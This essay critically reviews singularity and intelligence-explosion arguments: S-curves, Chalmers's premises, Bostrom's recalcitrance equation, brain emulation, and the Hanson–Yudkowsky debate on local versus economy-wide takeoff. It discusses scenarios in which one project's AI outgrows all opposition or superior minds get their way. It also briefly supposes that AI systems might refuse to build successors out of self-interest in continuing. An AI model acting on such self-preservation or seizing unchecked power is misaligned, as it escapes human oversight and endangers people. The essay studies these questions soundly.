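Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, thinks the population story is typical. In the 2013 volume, he argues that technological progress always levels off after periods when it appears to accelerate. On this view, an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve, such as the logistic curve that describes bacteria filling a dish.

Exponential growth and an S-curve are very hard to tell apart early on. Suppose both start at 1 and grow at nearly the same rate at first, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential has doubled five times, to 32, the S-curve has reached 31. After eight doublings they are at 256 and 204, and after ten they are at 1,024 and 506. Someone who had data from only the first five doublings, with ordinary measurement error, could not know that a ceiling existed.

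For the same reason, this person could not know where the ceiling was. With a ceiling of 10,000, the S-curve would also have reached about 32 after five doublings. Modis is surely right that growth stops somewhere, but that doesn't show it will stop soon. A ceiling would undermine Vinge's argument only if it lay at or below the human level, because he was concerned with minds greater than ours.

Kurzweil had answered the general objection in his 2001 essay. He agreed that each method runs out, and predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, but he argued that another method replaces each exhausted one. Computing had already moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and its growth had continued through every change.

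This is good evidence about computing in the twentieth century. It is much less convincing as evidence for a general law of technology, since we discuss computing because new kinds of hardware kept replacing old ones. Airliners are a counterexample. Jets replaced propellers, but passengers today fly at about the same speed as in the 1960s, and Concorde retired in 2003 without a replacement. Kurzweil's law doesn't let us predict which technologies will keep improving as computers did and which will level off as airliner speeds did.

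Plebe and Perconti reject the second step of the Argument from Acceleration as applied to AI. Their "slowdown hypothesis" is that the recent history of AI and neuroscience points away from a singularity because progress towards human-like machines was slowing, though they don't consider such machines impossible. This argument also extended a past trend, and the trend reversed. The chapter came out just as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to produce rapid gains.

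### Looking for acceleration in the economy

An alternative to extending a curve is to work out what the economy would look like shortly before a singularity and check whether it looks like that now. The economist William Nordhaus did this in a paper he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model, whether growth speeds up depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they are good substitutes, firms use more and more of them as they get cheaper, and growth accelerates. Otherwise, the inputs that don't get cheaper limit growth.

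Nordhaus derived several signs of an approaching singularity. On the demand side, people would spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose production improves fastest. On the supply side, productivity growth would accelerate, and eventually wage growth would too. Capital would receive a rising share of national income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of all capital.

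Most of these tests failed. Spending had not shifted towards the fast-improving goods, and neither productivity nor wages were accelerating. The two tests about shares passed, since capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen. But these changes were slow, and when Nordhaus extrapolated them, he got dates for a singularity towards the end of the century or beyond. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

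The failed tests are good evidence that an economic singularity was not already under way when Nordhaus wrote, but weaker evidence about the future, particularly if Hanson is right that growth comes in sudden steps. Similar tests in 1700 would have found few signs of the industrial revolution. The dates Nordhaus got from the two passing tests are also extrapolations, so they deserve the same caution as other extrapolations.

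A mechanism helps because we can check its individual steps as well as total population. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The last step failed when richer parents chose to have fewer children, and this was visible in birth rates long before it was visible in total population. If AI systems could do research, their owners could turn extra output into extra researchers by buying more computers, which might restore that step. Whether growth would then accelerate depends on how much progress the added researchers make, which can't be determined from past population or output alone.

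## An unforeseeable break, and the routes through changed human minds

Vinge also relied on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, when he wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But his main claim is that once such minds exist, we will have to discard the models we use to foresee the future, and that claim doesn't depend on the trend or the date.

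Vinge argued from an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests bodies in the real world over many generations. People can simulate the world in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that beings who ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond our past as we are beyond the lower animals.

Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would differ from us in kind. He didn't think speed alone would produce the second kind, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at a single human insight. A weakly superhuman mind could surprise us as modern physics would surprise Newton, who could have learned it from a good teacher, but a strongly superhuman mind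 might do things we couldn't follow even with an explanation.

### What a weaker mind can still predict

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. The forecast works because both players want to win, the rules are fixed, and the ratings summarise many earlier games. The rules also limit what skill can achieve, since even a grandmaster can't win with only a king left.

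Only some of this carries over to superhuman minds. They would still need energy and materials, and couldn't send a signal faster than light. If we knew what such a mind wanted, we could expect it to succeed wherever its resources allowed, even without knowing how. But we may not know what it wants, and we have no record of past contests with it.

People who think superhuman minds would be wholly unpredictable often compare us to insects, which supposedly understand nothing about humans. In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney argued that an insect's instincts amount to a model of its world that covers people fairly well. Butterflies flee from us as they do from any large animal, while lice and cockroaches thrive in our company. He concluded that we might predict some simple things about posthuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

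His examples are a little too optimistic. A butterfly's instincts don't warn it that a farmer is about to plough its meadow, though the ploughing matters more to it than most of what it can predict. Insects also developed their successful instincts through millions of years of trial and error, and we would have had no such practice.

So a superior mind is partly predictable. We may be able to predict that it will get its way, but not what the world will look like afterwards. That is too little for a novelist who wants to describe that world, but it may be enough for a government deciding whether to let anyone build such a mind.

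In the 1998 discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two points: a few more years of technical progress could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, and progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson complained that this left out speed. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast events would move, but he didn't include them in his concept.

Hanson was right that the speed of change is a separate matter from whether it can be foreseen. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, imagined people dissolving into an inhuman "soup of thinking abilities". No novelist could write stories about that world, yet an economist might observe only a modest rise in output. Progress can also accelerate and remain predictable. Suppose a chess program doubles in speed after a year, again after six months, and again after three. Its progress accelerates, but the forecast that it will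 beat every human becomes more likely to be right.

### What makes a being posthuman

One participant suggested that a singularity is really a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent. In a reply included by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that an enhanced person would see it that way, but he thought the metaphor didn't fit a change as great as an embryo's growth into a child. That raises the question of when our descendants would stop being human, which the philosopher David Roden tries to answer in the collection by Eden and colleagues.

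Roden thinks biology explains species without essences, so he doesn't look for an essential human property that posthumans would lack. He also rejects the idea that posthumans must have greater abilities than ours. They might gain an ability we have no concept of and lose one we have, such as thinking thoughts that a sentence can express.

His "disconnection thesis" defines a posthuman by its relation to a system he calls the Wide Human. The system consists of biological people and the things that depend on them and help keep it going, including cities, domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. A being is posthuman if technical changes have taken it out of this system, so that it can function and reproduce independently, or if it descends from such a being. Descent can be biological or technical, so an AI system can be our descendant just as a genetically altered child can.

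This definition doesn't include intelligence. A self-copying machine no smarter than a rat would seem to qualify if it could find its own power and spare parts in the wild, while a superintelligence that ran only as long as people maintained its power stations would not. Disconnection is therefore one kind of break in history that requires neither accelerating growth nor a mind above the human level.

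Roden also holds that we can't evaluate posthumans in advance. Disconnection implies nothing about what a being is like inside, so we would have to wait and see. It would be different if human beings were moral agents by their very nature. Losing moral agency would then be one way to become posthuman, and we could recognise it as a loss beforehand. Roden calls our situation an impasse, because our technology may produce posthumans and we ought to consider whether that would be good or bad, but we may be unable to. He concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming them, to find out.

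This conclusion is weak. Wanting to know what is in an unlabelled bottle is a poor reason to drink from it. Roden himself allows that some posthumans might quickly bring about the extinction of everyone else, in which case nobody would be left to use the information. His definition also lets us predict that a being that can live and reproduce without us will probably need some of the same energy and materials as we do, and will have no need of us. We can judge that danger beforehand even if we can't tell whether the being's own life would be worth living.

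### Networks and interfaces

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, human-computer interfaces so close that we might reasonably call the user superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought people paid too little attention to networks and interfaces, which he called "intelligence amplification". He expected this route to be much easier than AI because it starts from minds that already work. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

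In this feedback loop, people use computers to design better computers. Sullivan observed in 1998 that engineers already used earlier chips to lay out and simulate each new one. Each round takes roughly two years. He saw no reason for the loop to make growth explosive rather than exponential, and it has continued for decades since without doing so.

Closer links between brains and machines could make each round of improvement longer. Vinge thought adding a high-capacity connection to a fully formed brain was almost intractable, and proposed experiments in which the connection would be present while an animal embryo's brain was forming. If people ever did the same with human embryos, they would have to wait for a child to grow up before they could judge the result and design a better version.

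Chess also suggests that amplification may not last. Vinge wanted tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and for some years such teams could beat the best programs. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In any such team, if the machine keeps improving and the person doesn't, the person's contribution gradually becomes negligible.

### Rewriting the genome

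Pearce, in the collection by Eden and colleagues, expects people to improve the human brain. In the slower version of his "biointelligence explosion", parents first select embryos and later edit them, and their more intelligent children develop better methods for the next generation. Each round takes at least 25 years, the time a child needs to grow up and become a scientist. Pearce accepts that the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" and doesn't call this a singularity.

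In the faster version, adults edit their own genes with the help of AI, then use the intelligence they gain to improve both the software and the next edits. Pearce admits that a proper trial in long-lived humans would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals, but he expects "biohackers" to go ahead anyway.

One of Pearce's own examples illustrates the danger. Researchers gave mice extra copies of the gene for a receptor called NR2B, and the mice learned better but apparently also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person who copied the experiment might alter a second gene to dull the pain. He concedes that the factors to consider would soon multiply, but trusts that powerful software would help.

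The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, who wrote the comment on Pearce's chapter, had seen a similar plan fail. In the 1980s engineers hoped to build intelligent robots in layers, perfecting simple behaviours before adding more complex ones. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. Nourbakhsh fears that biohackers would spend all their time undoing unintended consequences. To avoid this they would need a simulator that matched the real world, and he doesn't think steady progress in computing speed will provide one.

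If he is right, Pearce's loop isn't very fast. People who edited their own brains without a simulator would have to live with the changes for years to learn whether they had worked. With a good enough simulator, each round might take days. But a program that could predict how an altered brain would think would already be close to a brain emulation, so the biological route would need the digital one to come first.

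By 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering couples embryo selection based on scores that included predicted intelligence. The likely gains are small. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, while another company, Heliospect, was claiming more than six by 2024. Even at six points per generation, a family would need five generations to gain 30 points, or 150 years if generations are 30 years apart.

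In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a way to fit many generations of embryo selection into a few years. Scientists might turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use these to produce new embryos, and repeat. Nobody has done this with human cells. Even if it worked, the resulting children would still have to grow up before they could improve the method.

Gene-editing treatments for living patients can be developed quickly. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a drug that they and their collaborators had designed for him in about six months. It corrected a single mutation in his liver cells. But intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, many of which act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult might raise intelligence very little.

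### Copying a brain

The neuroscientist Randal Koene argues that we should make human minds "substrate-independent" by moving them onto computers. His preferred method is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, work out how each component responds to its inputs, and reproduce all of this in software. In 2012 he thought the necessary projects could be finished within a few decades.

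Koene explains how this differs from an ordinary simulation by imagining fifty programs that each control the temperature of a dishwasher. Somebody who studies them and writes a fifty-first has made a simulation, while somebody who copies one line by line has made an emulation, and can do so without understanding how the program works.

The feedback loop would begin once the first emulation was running. Researchers would have access to every operation in the copied mind, so they could change something, test the result and reverse it if it went wrong. They could also make copies and run them faster. An emulation running at 100 times human speed could complete a month-long test in just over seven hours. Later rounds might therefore take only days, compared with decades for the first.

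But faster and more numerous copies of a human mind are only weakly superhuman, as Vinge said of uploaded minds in 1998. To go further, researchers would have to know which changes make a mind better, and copying a brain doesn't tell them that. They could try changes by trial and error, but Koene himself takes seriously the possibility that human intelligence is finely balanced and that most changes would damage it.

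Philip Rubin's comment on Koene's chapter raises a related difficulty with copying a brain. He asks how we would emulate a chair. A person sits on it, a mouse shelters under it and an elephant might step on it, so what counts as a faithful copy depends on what the chair is for. Rubin thinks a brain is far harder, because its functions range "from neuron to neighborhood". Koene hopes to avoid this problem by copying small components without a theory of the whole. But no scan records everything, and we have to know which details matter to choose what to leave out.

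In his chapter for Eden and colleagues, the biologist Dennis Bray separates what brains do from how they are built. He wrote that within a decade machines might match people at any intellectual task we cared to specify, but he doubted that anyone could reproduce the brain's structure. A single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains hundreds of kinds of protein. The connections form over years of development in an active body, and they keep changing throughout life.

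Bray's example is a 2009 IBM simulation with a billion simple neurons and ten trillion synapses, comparable to the numbers in a cat's brain. It produced waves of activity somewhat like those in a real brain, but Bray judged it less effective than an electric kettle. It couldn't smell food or tell day from night.

Koene replied that Bray had confused replicating a brain with understanding one. IBM's network had generic connections, whereas an emulation would copy those of a particular brain. He argued that if researchers capture how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, they capture everything the neurons produce, including a sense of humour. They could sometimes represent complicated chemistry very simply, for instance with a switch that puts a neuron into one mode or another.

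This is a good answer to Bray's point about development, because copying an adult brain avoids repeating its childhood. It is less convincing about change, because a copy that reproduced the wiring but not the rules for how the wiring changes would soon stop behaving like the original and couldn't learn. Bray's point about development also still applies if researchers want a new kind of mind instead of a copy. A redesigned brain might need a childhood of its own, which would take twenty years unless they could speed up both the brain and the world around it.

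Since then, neuroscientists have made much more progress in mapping brains than in simulating them. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model in which every neuron follows the same simple electrical rule. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons are involved in feeding. This supports Koene, since the model left out most of the chemistry that Bray lists. But the model's synapses were fixed, so it couldn't learn.

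In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium described a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. Koene had called for this combination of structural and functional data, because each can be used to check the other. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of this sample.

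A map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to emulate the brain. Scientists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet produced an emulation that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. One reason is that the diagram doesn't record how strong the connections are or how they change with experience.

Koene wanted emulation to arrive before AI overtook people, so that humans could take part in what followed. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, and the order he hoped for now looks unlikely unless AI speeds up the neuroscience.

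## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

If AI surpasses people before anyone emulates a brain, the next question is whether AI systems can build much better AI systems. Good thought they "unquestionably" would. In 2010 Chalmers rewrote his reasoning as an argument with numbered premises:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
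3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" means superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than a forecast of an overnight takeover, and could be true even if machines took eighty years to get from the human level to superintelligence. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

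A "defeater" is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that each premise of a talk by Chalmers held only if nothing got in the way, and that Chalmers wouldn't define his terms. In his paper, Chalmers defines his terms and anticipates the first complaint. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be trivial. On his narrower definition, lacking the capacity to build better machines doesn't count as a defeater, so the argument fails if machines lack that capacity.

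### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that we will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking the question would live on such a planet, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, though he agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence.

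Other critics doubt that a machine could be intelligent. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A machine that designs better machines has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. Roger Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, and Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes. The first premise seems fairly safe over a period of centuries, unless the mind depends on something non-physical that nobody can reproduce.

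The second premise depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if we can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because improving how we conceive doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. He thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible.

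The AI researcher Toby Walsh questioned this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointing out that a machine-learning method often reaches a certain standard at a task and then stops improving, however much its designers adjust it. This does happen, but the premise fails only if every method stops at or below the standard of the best humans. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and within days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a world champion.

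Go is an easy case because the rules determine who has won. A system that learns by imitating human writing has no such rules to judge its output, and might level off near the standard of its best examples. The second premise is therefore strongest in fields where a machine can check its own results. AI research is partly such a field, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method improves test results.

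### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise with a chain of machines. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. It creates a second machine more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the second creates a third, and so on until one is superintelligent. He suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Steps of 10 per cent would then reach it in 49 generations.

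Each step in the chain depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that it might fail because of diminishing returns, with each gain smaller than the last. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in 2012. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ, which fixes a minimum size for every step. Chalmers is correct, but this only means that McDermott has to reject the proportionality thesis instead of the argument's logic.

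Chalmers also doesn't need "always". He says the thesis could cover just one type of system and the first hundred or so generations. The table shows how much latitude this gives the argument. In each row the first machine is 10 per cent better than a human, and the rows differ in how quickly later gains shrink.

| Size of each gain | Generations to reach 100 times human level | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
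| Always 10% | 49 | None |
| 1% smaller than the last | 65 | About 17,000 times |
| 3% smaller than the last | Never | About 26 times |
| Half the last | Never | About 1.2 times |

Thorstad warns that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes large when it compounds over many cycles. The third row supports him, since gains that shrink by just 3 per cent a generation stop well short of Chalmers's target. Returns also diminish in the second row, but there superintelligence is delayed by only sixteen generations. Evidence that returns diminish is therefore not enough to refute the third premise unless it also shows how fast they diminish.

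Chalmers offers very little evidence on this. He argues that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so we can't infer that the pattern would continue through a long series of improvements. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't invent computers. It is also unclear whether the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or whether his machines could design anything themselves.

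These objections are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis as a plausible guess. Chalmers came close to saying so in his reply, where he wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

The thesis clearly fails for some activities. Chalmers recounts that a teacher at one of his talks proposed a "teaching explosion". A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers, and so could train an even better one. Nobody expects this to happen. One reason is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better won't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Another is that every pupil has a human brain, which limits what even the best training can achieve. The first reason might also apply to AI, but the second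 doesn't, because an AI designer can change the equivalent of the brain.

### What Chalmers thinks could stop it

Chalmers sorts the obstacles by which part of the argument they would undermine. Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself. We might be near the upper limit of intelligence, we might be just short of the point where a designer can build something better than itself, or returns might diminish. He finds the first implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the maximum.

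Chalmers also considers an objection that compares improving AI to climbing a hill. A designer who makes only small improvements may get stuck on a low peak, where every step leads down, even though there are higher peaks elsewhere. He replies that AI designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many paths upwards, and that an intelligent designer can leap to a promising area instead of getting there by small steps.

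Correlation obstacles would make the explosion uninteresting, because programs might become far better at programming without getting any better at science, war or politics. Chalmers regards this as an open question, but he points out that a brilliant programmer with no talent for science might still be able to write a program that has that talent.

The remaining obstacles are the defeaters. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money, and Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature end because something runs out. He also admits that the boundary between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it is blurry. A machine that could design a better successor but couldn't get the chips to build it might be described either way. If we say it has the capacity, a permanent chip shortage would leave his argument sound even though there would be no superintelligence.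 A forecast therefore also needs an estimate of the shortages.

Motivational defeaters, which Chalmers considers the most likely kind, arise when people or machines don't want to continue. Governments might ban the research. Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the United States wouldn't ban it, because a foreign power would probably develop advanced AI first if it did. The machines might also decide that creating successors is against their interests. Human parents know that their children will eventually replace them, but an AI system that could run indefinitely would have more to lose.

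One machine that badly wanted to create a better one might be enough to overcome such reluctance. Chalmers thinks nothing could stop that machine if it were the first AI+, but existing AI+ systems might stop it otherwise.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom, a philosopher, made the growth assumption more explicit in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

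Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If both stay constant, intelligence grows linearly. Once the system does most of the design work itself, optimization power may rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I² and the curve is hyperbolic. According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

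The argument therefore depends on recalcitrance, and Bostrom gives several reasons to expect it to be low. If the first human-level AI is a brain emulation, its makers could quickly simplify it to make it run faster, or emulate more people. They could feed a system much more knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress, and could run it on more or better hardware. A single clever idea about software might complete the system. Once a system passed some threshold of general reasoning, it might also improve much faster by applying that reasoning to itself.

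Thorstad finds the first three reasons plausible but insufficient. New technologies often improve quickly at first, and Bostrom concedes that emulations might soon reach diminishing returns. Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress and it hasn't made us superintelligent. This is a little unfair, because nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of the library, and a mind that knew all of it might notice connections that nobody else could. But a machine could make that gain only once. Thorstad says the other two reasons only restate the hope that an explosion will happen, and he is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for them.

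Bostrom also used history to argue that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He supposed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would imply this relation. Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant. Economists found that each doubling of chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance had been rising.

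That doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition, which concerns the effort per unit, not per doubling. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about three-million-fold, and so did the number of units added each year. Eighteen times the effort produced three million times as many units, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 160,000. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/I^0.8, a little slower than Bostrom assumed. If effort grew in proportion to I, his equation would still give hyperbolic growth.

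Thorstad's other objection, that capacity isn't intelligence, is much stronger. He doubts that computers became millions of times more intelligent over this period. If intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, the cost per transistor can fall while the cost per unit of intelligence rises. We can't use Bostrom's formula to tell whether this is happening until somebody defines the unit.

### One machine or a whole economy

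In their chapter of the 2013 volume, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed advantages that a machine with human-level intelligence would have over a person. It could use far more computing hardware than fits in a skull. Its signals could travel at close to the speed of light, compared with at most about 75 metres per second in human nerves. It could also carry out long chains of steps that the brain is too slow for. Its owners could copy and edit it. The copies could all share one goal and might be free of many human reasoning errors.

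These advantages are good reasons to believe Chalmers's second premise, but weaker reasons to believe the third, because most of them are one-off gains. Copying is the main exception, since more hardware allows more copies, which can do more research. But copies of one researcher share that researcher's blind spots, and the thousandth may add less than the first. A company that hires a thousand human researchers gets a variety of ideas, but it has to recruit less talented people once it has hired the best.

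Robin Hanson accepts that our successors may be far more capable than we are. In his comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) compares AI to later generations of people and opposes fixing its values in advance. A reader objected below the comment that a computer virus or a nuclear weapon could also be called our descendant, and nobody would treat those as children.

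Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over where the growth would happen. They argued about it at length in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011, and a free e-book, described by Econlib (2013), later collected the exchange. The exchange begins with Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?", about an imaginary company whose tools all help improve one another. The company tells investors that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson expected most investors to doubt this, because real toolmakers buy most of what they need and sell what they invent, so improvements spread.

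His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built computer tools, including the mouse, partly to help his team build better tools, but the team didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, because the tools made Engelbart's engineers somewhat more productive but didn't improve their brains, which did the hard part of the work. An AI system that rewrote its own code would be improving the part that does that work.

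*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's fifteen arguments against a "local" explosion, in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within days to months. In several of them, Hanson doubts that a single great idea about how to organise a mind could matter so much. He says that overall architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research, and that brains resemble cities, which work well because of a mass of good detail. A small team might find one great idea before anyone else, but it couldn't collect that much detail in secret.

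Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from biology. Human brains are about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, yet people have been to the Moon. Evolution produced this difference in only a few million years, apparently without each gain taking longer than the last. Hanson replies that our ancestors beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. A small change in the brain might be enough to let a species copy ideas reliably, and the ideas would then accumulate. Both accounts fit the same fossils, so we can't use human evolution to decide between them.

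A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that Hanson's sources were much weaker than his confident one-line claims, and Muehlhauser, who had defended the opposite position in 2013, agreed. Hanson's claim that proposals for new AI architectures were increasingly rare soon looked doubtful. A year after he made it, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most later language models. Architecture therefore mattered more than he had expected, although much of the later progress came from training larger models on more text. The design also spread to rivals, as he had predicted, and they adopted it almost immediately because the researchers had published it.

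The engineer J. Storrs Hall suggested another feedback loop in a comment on the same post. Once AI began to work, money and talent would flow into the field and produce results that attracted more money, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aeroplane in Paris. The whole industry would accelerate, with no self-improving machine at its centre. Hall thought Hanson was probably right to reject a local explosion, but criticised his view that brain emulation was likely within the century and AI wasn't.

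The whole-economy view doesn't contradict Chalmers's argument, because he doesn't argue that one machine must pull ahead. Chalmers reports that Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores were rising by three points a decade, so three centuries would add 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Hanson also expected economic and cultural growth to speed up, but Chalmers says Hanson gave no argument for such a large increase.

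Who ends up in control depends heavily on where the growth happens. If improvements spread through trade, many firms and governments would have powerful systems that could check one another, but if they stayed inside one project, its machine might face no serious opposition. Econlib agreed with Hanson that any takeoff would be gradual and decentralised, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

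### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of a mind that improves by itself. He argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for long, because it suits a human body and upbringing. He added that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, a single person can't design an AI much like a human mind, though a civilisation might. He concluded that improving one machine's brain wouldn't let it improve itself without limit, because its surroundings would hold it back.

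Several of Chalmers's critics had said something similar about bodies and culture. Chalmers replied that AI can have both. Engineers can give a system a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment for it, which takes some computing power. Language models also start with a large part of human culture because they learn from what people have written.

Brains clearly matter as well as surroundings. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son for nine months. She kept up with him at many tasks but never learned to speak. If culture explained nearly all of human ability, she should have done better.

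This reply works against the claim that an explosion is impossible, but Chollet still has a point about speed. If a system learns partly from the world, each generation must wait for results. A thousand brilliant chemists sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Experiments, factories and other people would then limit how fast each generation could improve on the last.

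In the paper mentioned earlier, Walsh distinguished being intelligent at a task from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. A superb chess player may have no idea how to write a chess program or train a better player. Good's machine is by definition a better designer than we are, so Walsh's objection applies instead to people who assume only that a machine is more intelligent than we are in some general sense and expect the same result.

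Chalmers had conceded that more intelligent systems need not be better designers, so he restated the argument without referring to intelligence. Suppose that some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, goes along with an equal or greater ability to create systems that have G. If we can build a system with more G than we have, then G will explode, and so will any other capacity that depends on it closely enough. The chess champion is not a counterexample, because skill at chess isn't a capacity like G.

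This is the best reply to Walsh, and developers can make it stronger by training systems specifically to write software and do AI research, rather than hoping general intelligence will include those skills. But advocates who make this reply can count progress on examinations or conversation as evidence for an explosion only if the same systems also get better at building AI. Walsh's distinction is also a good reason to doubt the proportionality thesis even for G, since a program that writes excellent software from instructions may have few ideas about what to try next.

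### A weaker hypothesis

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level. He also accepts that an explosion is physically possible and that the proportionality thesis may have held for a while. He objects to the claim that growth would be sustained through many orders of magnitude, because he finds Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for it too weak.

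Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson accept part of this in their reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate the strong hypothesis that Thorstad attacks from a weak one, which is roughly that once AI systems can contribute to AI research, a short period of rapid progress will change what those systems can do in ways that matter for safety. They consider the weak version nearly as worrying as the strong one and the objections to it much less convincing. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

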